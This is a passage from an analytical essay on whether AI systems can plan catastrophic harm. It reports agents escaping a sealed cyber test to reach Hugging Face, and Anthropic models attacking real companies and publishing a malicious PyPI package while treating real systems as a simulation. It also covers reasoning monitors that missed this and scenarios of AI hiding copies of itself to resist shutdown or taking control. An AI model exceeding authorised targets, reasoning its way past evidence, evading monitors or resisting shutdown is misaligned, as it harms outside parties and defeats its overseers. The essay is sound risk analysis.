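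If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, people could stop the outbreak by cleaning each one within a little over four days on average. An administrator watching company servers might manage that, but the owner of a television box may never find out that it is infected. Cleaning has to be faster than spreading to stop a worm, and such devices may hardly ever be cleaned, so even a slow worm can grow if nobody looks for it.

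### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The Toronto worm exploited kinds of flaws and mistakes that people had already described. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, some of its agents exploited a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI was running them through CyberGym, a test of how well models find new vulnerabilities, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that several models used that flaw to break out and then reached Hugging Face's live systems.

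These agents do not seem brittle in the way that worms were. They found a way through a barrier that their developers had intended to be impassable, and unlike the Toronto worm, they had no published description of the flaw to work from. This is evidence of competence in a new case, though it does not establish any inner life.

The critic can point out that the whole incident took place inside computers, where an agent can try something and see the result at once. The incident still counts against the claim that AI whose understanding is disputed must fail outside familiar conditions, but it doesn't show how the same agents would manage where each attempt takes days and destroys equipment.

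The incident also suggests that once brittleness has gone, control may come from whoever runs the agents. OpenAI could switch these agents off because they were running in its own test. No company could do the same to a worm that carried its model from one stolen machine to the next.

### Real systems that the models treated as a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs, where it found three incidents in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which requires breaking into a machine and retrieving a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) stresses that, unlike in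 OpenAI's case, these models needed no unknown flaw to get out.

The fictional target in one exercise shared its name with a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

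Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, aimed at its fictional target, on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it during the hour or so before PyPI removed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms, which install new packages to check them.

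Mythos 5 seems to have failed to connect its symbols with the things they stood for. It noticed that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then decided that the internet around it, including the real package library, was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When the security firms' scanners installed the package, it took them for part of the exercise. Anthropic thought that a person going to the same lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise. This fits Mitchell's view that fluent systems lack the background knowledge that people use to recognise what kind of situation they are in.

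The failure did not make anyone safer. An attack that works on a realistic copy of a server also works on the real one, so mistaking the server for a copy left the model just as able to break in and removed a reason to stop. Anthropic's July report draws a similar lesson, that the difference between acceptable and harmful action can depend on the model's understanding of its situation.

The critic's argument conflates two kinds of understanding. One is knowing how a system will respond to an action, which makes plans succeed. The other is knowing what the system is and who depends on it, which gives a planner reasons to hold back. The models here had a good deal of the first but made poor use of the second. A catastrophe would require the first, so having little of the second offers no protection and may increase the danger.

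The confusion partly spoiled the plan. Mythos 5's package harmed a company the model had not known existed, and the session ran out of time while the model was preparing another. Mistakes like these would have hindered the model if its aim had been to do lasting damage to a chosen target.

By the time of a later assessment, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and had widened its search to about 481 million records without finding anything else as serious. In that assessment, it gave up part of the grounding explanation. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of the task.

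The assessment rests largely on experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers took each output the model had received during the incident and showed it, without the rest of the record, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs probably came from real systems. The model could therefore recognise real evidence, but during the incident it had clearly labelled its evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

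Researchers also restarted the model from points in the record after changing what it had just seen. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of cases in which the model said it was real from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead in about 45 per cent of cases either way. When the output included an explicit statement that the system was live and on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22 per cent of trials it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

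A reminder about which systems were in bounds stopped the model in 90 per cent of trials if it came right before the next action, but in only 40 per cent if the model took three more turns first. Instructions and evidence had less effect the longer the model continued.

A critic could still call this a lack of understanding, because someone who can recognise a real gun in a photograph but not in the middle of a game does not have a dependable grasp of guns. That is a reasonable use of the word, and it means the fault lies in applying knowledge under pressure. But it also means that a system can have grounding in one context and lose it in another, which fits poorly with the claim that AI lacks grounding altogether.

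Opus 4.7 does not fit the simple grounding explanation. It recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its mistake was about permission, and a person who understands the physical world well can make the same mistake.

The best evidence that a more accurate understanding of the situation prevents harm is the internal research model, which stopped attacking as soon as it had one. But this may have been luck, since the model usually kept attacking when researchers replayed parts of its run.

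Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret these events, and it used AI models to sort much of the evidence. It has agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic's tests of newer models are partly encouraging. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result is little evidence of how they would behave if they were wrong.

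Anthropic tested whether several automated monitors would have caught the incidents by running them on the records. Some would have, but monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness would have missed Mythos 5, because that reasoning led them to accept its false belief that the internet was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

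## Whether such systems can plan and act in the physical world

The claim grounding critics make is about the physical world, so nothing that adaptive worms and escaped agents have done on networks refutes it. In the physical world, an attempt can take days to show a result and may ruin the equipment.

### Why physical plans are harder

On a computer, repetition can make up for an unreliable method. A method that works once in a hundred attempts will probably succeed within 300 attempts, which take five hours if each takes a minute. If each attempt requires waiting a week for cells to grow, 300 attempts take almost six years, or about seven months if split across ten laboratories. The attempts also use up materials and give other people time to notice.

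Much of the physical world is also hidden. A program that can read every line of a file still can't see a worn bearing from outside the machine, and neither can a person. People guess at such things partly by using the unwritten knowledge that Mitchell describes.

Attacks on physical systems are also harder to rehearse. An attacker can often install the same software as the target and practice until the attack works. A power station can't be copied so easily, so the attacker has to practice on a model or a simulation. Stuxnet's builders needed mock centrifuges for this reason. Any mistake in the model or simulation carries over into the plan.

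### Fetching a ball

Carrying out a physical plan means repeating four steps: perceiving the situation, predicting what an action will do, acting, and recovering when the result differs from the prediction. In Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog, a model managed the early steps but failed at recovery.

In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and tried to program four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the team that could not. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model Anthropic had at the time, could not do the work alone because it got stuck on connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, a follow-up also called *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 without human help. In under ten minutes, it finished the four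 tasks that both teams had completed, which had taken the faster team three hours.

To fetch the ball with the robot, Opus 4.7 first wrote a program that found the ball in the camera's picture, although the method it chose was outdated. It also predicted, correctly at least in outline, that a push from behind would send the ball back towards the start. It moved the robot into position and pushed, but the ball went off course. People using a hand controller could see how an error like this related to their last command and adjust the next one, and with some practice they got the ball back to the start. Opus 4.7 controlled its pushes poorly and never brought the ball back.

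The volunteers who tried to write a program for the same job also failed, but a researcher with more robotics experience succeeded, so the robot was capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models would very likely succeed with more time and supporting software, but they work for the company that makes Claude and had not yet demonstrated this.

A model can also make bad predictions because it misunderstands its own body. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could steer a small wheeled robot through the stages of delivering butter to someone. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people steering the same robot remotely averaged 95 per cent. In one stage the recipient had moved, and none of the six models asked where the person had gone. During testing, one model drove the robot towards some stairs to photograph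 them as a warning to people, and the robot went over the edge. The scores are for 2025 models, all of which their developers have since replaced.

### Recovering from mistakes

Recovery matters most in long plans, and a newer model is better at it. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, as it controlled robots directly by writing numbers such as the position of a gripper. The model had to state the immediate aim of each action, so the researchers could identify failed actions even in tasks that later succeeded. Across 12 sets of tasks, the model eventually corrected 57.7 per cent of its failed actions. About half of its successful attempts included at least one failure.

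The 57.7 per cent figure can replace a guess in the earlier example of a thirty-step plan in which each step works 90 per cent of the time. If the planner repairs that share of its failures, each step works about 95.8 per cent of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.577). The whole plan then works about 27 per cent of the time (0.9577³⁰ ≈ 0.27), compared with 4 per cent if the planner repairs nothing. The 90 per cent is invented, and the steps of a real plan would vary widely in difficulty, but the result suggests that recovery helps a great deal and still leaves long plans likely to fail.

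The kinds of mistake are harder for the critic to explain. Most were manual, such as failing to grasp an object or line up two parts. Handling the wrong object, or handling things in the wrong order, accounted for only 0.2 per cent of failed actions. If grounding means connecting the words for an object with the object on the table, GPT-6 Astra seems to have a good deal of it. The measure is generous, though, because it counts only actions that contradicted the aim the model had just stated, and so misses cases where the aim itself was foolish. GPT-6 Astra also judged the actions itself, but Du and colleagues found that its judgements agreed closely with people's on 400 actions.

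### Finding out what is hidden

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives models a different problem, in which the robot starts without information it needs. Its ten tasks take place in simulated kitchens. In one, the robot has to identify an odd parcel by weighing groups of parcels on a balance. In another, it levels a wobbly stand by watching which way a ball rolls. In a third, it works in the dark and must carry a lamp in the same gripper it uses to pick things up. The robot gets no instructions on how to investigate. It has to decide when it has enough information, then press a button to finish, and it cannot undo some of its earlier actions.

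Five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each made 500 attempts, and the best succeeded in 23 per cent. Poor execution explains only a minority of the failures. When the researchers supplied the hidden information and tested the required skills separately, the three strongest models could carry out most of them. In the full tasks, the models often stopped investigating and acted before they had enough evidence. They rarely prevented or repaired the disturbance their searching caused, and most struggled to learn by trial and error.

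These results fit those of Du and colleagues. A model that can see what it needs mostly fails in using its gripper, while one that has to discover what it needs mostly fails earlier, in deciding what to find out. The second failure is closer to what the critic has in mind. It resembles the difficulty in Jaeger's large worlds, where an organism must work out what the problem is before it can solve it. The 23 per cent success rate contradicts the view that no algorithm can do this at all, particularly since a single misplaced object makes the whole attempt a failure, but it supports the milder view that present models are weak at it.

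The weakness does not seem to be a general inability to handle unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of video games whose rules players have to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model generally needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed. The difference may arise because a wrong move in a game usually does little harm, while one in the kitchen can permanently shut away an object the robot needs. But the kitchen also requires the model to move around and combine views from three cameras, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most.

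### Moving to a new place

Brittleness is easy to find in robots. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested a version of Gemma, a fairly small open model from Google, on domestic tasks in simulated homes. Across 174 combinations of task and home, the model succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the same tasks in the main test house. It also broke rules, which it had never done in the main house. In seven of the eight homes with a cooking task, it switched off the stove while a resident was using it.

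Results from real homes are scarcer, and companies produce most of them. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a test by the robot maker Figure AI, whose robots completed 56 per cent of whole tasks in 30 homes they had not seen before. The company ran the test itself, but it counted an attempt as a failure if anyone had to step in for safety. Another company, 1X, sells a household robot with an expert on call to remotely supervise the chores it cannot yet do alone.

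*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, explains why some robots are already reliable. A hand reaching for a glass must be more precise than a delivery robot, which can be ten centimetres off course without trouble. Robots that pick items in warehouses succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, according to roboticists interviewed for the survey, because the owner can design the building around the machine. Few developers have shown a robot coping with new objects and places without retraining, and Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that robots can do this. The survey appeared in February 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, but its explanation for warehouse robots' success still matters because anyone trying to do harm against resistance would rarely be able to arrange the building first.

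The best models still fail at harder simulated tasks. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three of them completed none of 25 test tasks. On an easier set, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 32 per cent, and success fell as the robots became more complicated to control. Scores on the harder tasks may soon rise, however. Between them, the models completed 44 per cent of the easier tasks and earned partial credit on most of the others, which makes those tasks suitable for training.

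It may also be possible to record some of the unrecorded know-how. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 five human demonstrations of each of four tasks. Both did poorly at folding a cloth and closing a lid. Success rates rose when the demonstrations included people noticing an error and correcting it, though the size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only ten trials of each task per condition. The improvement suggests that part of what the models lacked was ordinary information about how things go wrong. The usual demonstrations leave this information out because they show only success, and people still had to supply it through physical demonstrations.

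### Advising people in a laboratory

An AI that can get people to act for it may not need a robot, which is why Ma and Narayanan gave their imagined agent a human helper. But a helper can replace a robot only if the AI can tell that person what to do. A trial in a real laboratory tested how well language models did this in 2025.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how biologists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to both the internet and the leading language models, with some safety filters switched off,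 and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people with language models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). This is no evidence that the models helped anyone finish, and only weak evidence that they didn't. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

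After seeing the results, the researchers devised a further analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that a language model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62, which spans a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. Participants with models also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps monitored.

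The pattern of failures only partly supports the idea that unrecorded know-how was the obstacle. Among people with only the internet, 55 per cent managed to grow cells, as did 69 per cent of those with models. The researchers had expected this to be difficult, because students usually learn sterile technique from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, so knowledge that nobody has put into words may be available on video. The models did worse at helping people assemble pieces of DNA, often giving wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Those are mistakes about symbols, which a critic would expect language models to handle relatively well.

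Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The models are now more than a year old, and their users were beginners who often could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. In other respects the trial was easier than reality, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to set it up or obtain materials. The trial tested whether models could help people who wanted to succeed, not whether an AI could direct people towards its own aim.

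### Getting people to help

An AI that needs people to do physical work for it has to pay, deceive or persuade them. *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, a Noahpinion post by the economist Noah Smith, quotes a 2022 scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, an AI orders biological materials by email, then bribes or persuades someone to combine them. That person has no idea they are working for an AI.

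Language models are already good at persuasion, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, describes four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. Competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people's opinions on political questions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

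The models' persuasive advantage over the debaters seems to come from quantity. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. So an AI might persuade people without unusual insight into how they think, which fits the view that capability matters more than understanding.

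When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could detect no effect on a new decision about donating. This fading would matter little if an AI needed someone's help for only an afternoon, but for a project lasting months, it would have to keep persuading its helpers or pay them.

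Donating a few pence is also very different from helping with something dangerous. The participants had volunteered for an online study and were giving to a well-known children's charity, so they had little to lose and no reason to be suspicious. Someone who receives a strange request can refuse it, ask a colleague or call the police. The experiments show that AI can change people's minds in a chat better than humans can, but they don't show that it could recruit accomplices.

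An AI could avoid refusals by hiding its purpose, but its helpers would then be less able to notice that an instruction makes no sense and suggest a better one. They could only follow instructions, as in Ma and Narayanan's example, so the AI would have to get the physical details right by itself. Even the novices in the laboratory trial, who knew what they were trying to make, could not correct many of the models' errors. Experienced biologists could correct more of them, but they would also be the people most likely to recognise a dangerous project, so an AI that relied more on its helpers' understanding would also give them more chances to stop it.

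### The industry an AI depends on

Even an AI with enough helpers would have a reason not to eliminate people, because people make and maintain the machines it runs on. Smith points out that an AI could safely do without people only if it controlled the whole chain that produces AI, from mining and refining minerals to making chips, building data centres and manufacturing robots. He considers this possible but "not immediate". He thinks robots are still rudimentary and that AI will need people to act for it in the physical world for years.

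Machines already do parts of this work. Rivière and Denain report that mining companies run thousands of self-driving trucks with little human oversight, and that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to insert connectors, with a claimed reliability of 99 per cent. But when they wrote, no robot could assemble a flat-pack dressing table, and none had attempted to connect all the cables inside a computer. Even a few gaps like these can matter. If running a chip plant takes 1,000 different jobs and robots can do 99 per cent of them, ten are left, and production might stop if any one of those goes undone.

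This dependence on people would deter only an AI that aims to keep running and knows what that requires. An AI that overestimated its robots might exterminate people and then break down. A poor grasp of the situation could thus remove a reason for restraint, as with the models that mistook real companies for part of an exercise. The dependence also wouldn't prevent an AI from taking permanent control and keeping people at work, which would be a catastrophe too. The objection is therefore strongest against scenarios in which an AI deliberately exterminates people in the near future.

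Smith worries more about harm that would not require a robot army. He imagines a terrorist who uses an AI to design viruses and take over automated laboratories to make them. Neither would need to keep industries such as mining running afterwards. Smith says he does not know whether this is possible. It would depend on how many laboratories could do the work without staff, and on whether an untested design would behave as the simulation predicted. The second condition is the critic's earlier question about physical knowledge. The laboratory trial did not address it because its participants were trying to make a known virus.

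### Results that would favour each side

RoboQuest is a fairly direct test because it separates a model's skill with objects from its ability to find out what it needs to know. If later models became much more dexterous but still failed most of the full tasks by acting too soon, that would support the critic's position. If a general model did nearly as well in unfamiliar kitchens as it did when researchers supplied the hidden facts, a critic could no longer say that present AI cannot investigate a physical situation and revise its plans. Researchers would need to confirm the result on real robots, since a simulated kitchen leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real one.

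Repeating the laboratory trial with current models and more people would show whether a model can supply the knowledge that its helpers lack. If people with models finished the core sequence several times as often as people without them, that would support the view that a missing body hardly matters. If the trial was large enough to detect a difference and found none, that would support the critic. Adding a third group of experienced biologists working without AI would help show how much of the remaining gap comes from practice.

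Smith's objection would weaken if robots kept a factory running for months with nobody inside, including through breakdowns its designers had not foreseen. Routine operation would not be enough, because machines can already work reliably in warehouses, where people have arranged everything for them.

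## What a catastrophe would require, and whether it needs a planner at all

AI's weakness at planning in the physical world is reassuring only if a catastrophe would require an AI that plans well there. The critic's second premise assumes this, which is plausible for some kinds of catastrophe and false for others, depending on what each would require beyond the damage software has already done.

### From lost money to lost lives

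In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons, which are that AI had been advancing very fast since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Amodei accepts that the attack hurt nobody and cost little. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked machines under one controller. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

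The table places that warning on one scale with the cases described earlier.

| Harm | Rough size | What it takes that the row above did not |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | $0.4 billion | A fault in one firm's software |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Code that spreads, and people who want to destroy data |
| A worst-case worm of the same kind | $100 billion | No lucky breaks for the defenders |
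| The botnet Amodei fears | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Agents that keep hold of machines while people try to remove them |
| Catastrophe | Hundreds of millions of deaths | Control of something that kills, or a failure of supplies that nobody can repair in time |
| Extinction | About 8 billion deaths | A way to reach every surviving group |

The step from the botnet to a catastrophe differs from the earlier steps because financial losses don't correspond to a fixed number of deaths. The 2008 financial crisis cost the world economy trillions of dollars, several times Amodei's figure, without killing anywhere near 200 million people. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so an attack that killed 200 million more within a year would raise the total to more than four times its normal level.

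An attack on computers could kill some people quickly, for example by disrupting emergency telephone services. To kill hundreds of millions, it would probably have to stop power, water and food deliveries across several continents for months, while repair crews tried to restore them. Recovery would be much harder if an opponent watched the repairs and broke things again than if a worm broke everything once, because the worm would leave the crews a fixed problem to solve. For this kind of catastrophe, the critic's premise about adaptive planning looks right.

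*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports security specialists' doubts about even the botnet scenario. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify thought a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, noted that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its machines, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. A company can cut off agents that use its model. Attackers who use an openly available model avoid that, but they still have to pay for computing unless they steal it, as the Toronto worm did. Even if they stole it, they could use only machines powerful enough to run the model, which are a small share of those on the internet.

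Others whom Sabin consulted thought a swarm could do great damage without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said it would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. NotPetya supports his view, since it entered through one accounting program. Several American outages in November 2026 also support it in a way, because they show that ordinary faults at large organisations can cause wide disruption without an attacker. *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, in International Business Times UK, reports that the outages affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, and that an unnamed technology contact of the homeland security secretary suspected a superintelligence. Investigators and the companies found a capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. Nothing suggests that these outages came close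 to causing mass deaths.

### What it would take to kill everyone

In 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

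Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they could not contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The pathogen would have to kill about 99.99995 per cent of 8.2 billion people to leave fewer than 4,000 survivors. His team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 per cent. But some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to infect or kill them in some other way.

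The remaining route was to heat the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective and gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would have to keep operating after society began to collapse, because killing the survivors would take further work. He concludes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but he finds it plausible that somebody could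 build one that had them all, perhaps unintentionally.

He also writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. This strongly supports the critic's premise, at least for extinction. Persuading helpers, avoiding inspectors and hunting for survivors all require changing the plan as an opponent responds.

It is more doubtful that the AI would need to aim for extinction. An AI that controlled much of the world's chemical industry might release dangerous gases as a side effect, just as the program in the factory example polluted the river. But people would have time to notice. If extinction required 300 megatons of gas and the industry released 10 megatons a year, it would take 30 years. The AI would have to overcome people's attempts to stop it throughout that time, which would require planning even if extinction were not its objective.

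The Existential Risk Observatory replied to the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that an AI that had taken control could order some people to kill others, which needs no advanced technology, as past genocides show. The AI could also get a small group to build weapons by giving them a false reason. It would not have to hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it.

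The reply weakens Vermeer's requirement that the AI manage without people, because the AI could keep its human workforce until very late. But the reply's scenario begins after people have permanently lost control, which already counts as a catastrophe under the definition used here. The hard part is explaining how they lost control, and an AI that still had to win it would not have unlimited time.

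RAND's test is also much stricter than that definition. An essay in Breakthrough Journal, which publishes writers who favour technological progress, criticised the study in November 2026 for setting aside nuclear war on the grounds that it would kill only hundreds of millions of people, or perhaps billions. Two hundred million people are about 2.4 per cent of the world's population, whereas RAND's test requires killing 99.99995 per cent. An AI, or anyone else, could therefore fall far short of Vermeer's task and still cause a catastrophe. The essay also challenges the assumption that an AI able to commandeer chemical plants in secret could not build more warheads, which suggests that the scenarios did not all give the AI the same abilities.

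### Checkpoints

Some critics argue that people would have many chances to stop an AI before it reached that point. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument from articles and interviews:

1. An AI more intelligent than people could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the whole economy and to give it access to weapons of mass destruction. Another is their ability to shut it down.
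3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people can prevent the threat by making appropriate decisions.

The psychologist Steven Pinker suggests not building a doomsday computer in the first place. In 2023, Blake Richards and three other researchers argued that AI depends on human industry, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since warned that AI could kill many people, mainly through misuse.

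An opportunity to intervene prevents harm only if people take it, so the argument shows only that disaster is avoidable, which many people who worry about AI already believe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail to stop a superintelligence. It could make money in financial markets, manipulate public opinion and break into military networks, so it would not need people to give it resources or access. It could also expect people to try to shut it down, and prepare by storing copies of itself in many places or making itself essential to the power grid.

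This reply relies heavily on Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. It therefore assumes that the AI is better than its guards at persuasion, planning and hacking. A grounding critic doubts that anyone can build such a system from present kinds of AI. Getting access to weapons and machinery could remain a serious obstacle for a weaker AI that is good at hacking but poor at judging physical situations.

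Several checkpoints give much less protection if they all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five, and each would stop a dangerous AI 80 per cent of the time. If they work independently, the AI has about one chance in 3,000 of getting past them all (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If they all depend on the same people noticing that something is wrong, an AI that deceives those people gets past all five checkpoints, and its chance may be as high as one in five. Schmidt's question assumes that somebody will notice, so his version of the argument is especially weak if the AI can hide its activity.

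Swoboda and colleagues find the decision not to build such an AI more promising. Developers would have to recognise a dangerous system before they finished it, although new abilities often surprise them. They would then have to cooperate. Swoboda and colleagues were pessimistic about this because no leading company had joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Companies have since become somewhat more willing to talk about slowing down. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to give outside evaluators the access its own employees have, including desks and laptops. OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same. This access is much less than an agreement not to build a dangerous system, but it might help evaluators recognise when a company is about to build one.

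People can also prepare for the checkpoints to fail. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that societies should become resilient enough to withstand misuse and accidents that nobody prevented. For example, they would rely more on filters and browsers to protect people from fraudulent emails than on AI models refusing to write them.

Players in a RAND crisis exercise reached a similar view. In the scenario, AI controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants wanted stronger infrastructure, a detailed response plan and better ways to analyse an AI attack, all in place before the crisis began. An exercise can show what its players found they lacked, but not whether those preparations would have worked.

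An adaptive opponent could attack the preparations too, and would try to destroy a company's backups first if it knew where they were. Resilience still has an advantage over a checkpoint because it can help even if nobody recognises the attack in time. Companies can deliberately keep offline copies instead of relying on the kind of luck that preserved Maersk's spare server during NotPetya.

### When people supply the plan

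All of this concerns an AI that works out how to cause a catastrophe and overcomes the people trying to stop it. But the AI might not need to plan the catastrophe. People can choose the target, decide when to act and when to hide, and revise the plan when something fails. The AI then only has to be good at the tasks they give it.

Swoboda and colleagues describe research from 2022 in which an AI system meant to find therapeutic molecules was easy to repurpose and could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Whoever repurposed the system supplied the aim, since the system itself had no plan to hurt anyone and no concept of a weapon. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that people can do severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy.

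Several of Vermeer's requirements are easier to meet if people run the plan. A government already has an objective, access to dangerous facilities and staff who can keep a secret. It would not need an AI that could survive without people, because it would not intend to kill its own people. The Sociable, a technology news site, summarises RAND as finding that AI could cause considerable devastation if it were programmed to, had enough access to critical systems and had the power to make decisions, all of which people could provide.

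It is hard to show what the AI would add. Governments with large nuclear arsenals can already kill hundreds of millions of people without it. Small groups have more to gain because they lack such weapons, but they also tend to lack the practical knowledge that the critic considers essential. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed fewer than 20 people. A list of molecules would not have given the sect a reliable way to make and spread them. AI makes a catastrophe by a small group much more likely only if it can supply that practical knowledge. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models did not settle whether it can.

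People who use AI to cause harm also limit the harm it can do. They can direct only so many systems at once, and they have to communicate, buy equipment and trust one another, which gives police and intelligence services chances to detect them. If the AI did more of the planning, these limits would weaken, but the danger would again depend on the AI's own competence.

A small group that used AI to rule everyone else permanently would be a borderline case. Some people would still be in control, so this would count as a catastrophe under the definition used here only if the group also killed on a vast scale. But most of humanity would have lost its say over the future.

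Some critics conclude that human failings are the real problem and that AI takeovers don't warrant much effort. Swoboda and colleagues answer that defenders of this view may end up calling every bad outcome a human failing, since somebody always built or used the machine. The claim would then be true of all technology and wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. This objection does not affect the narrower claim that people with bad intentions could use an AI to carry out their own plans.

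### Nuclear false alarms

Simple software could also cause an unplanned catastrophe if people connected it to a dangerous enough machine. Three Cold War false alarms show how little the software would have had to do.

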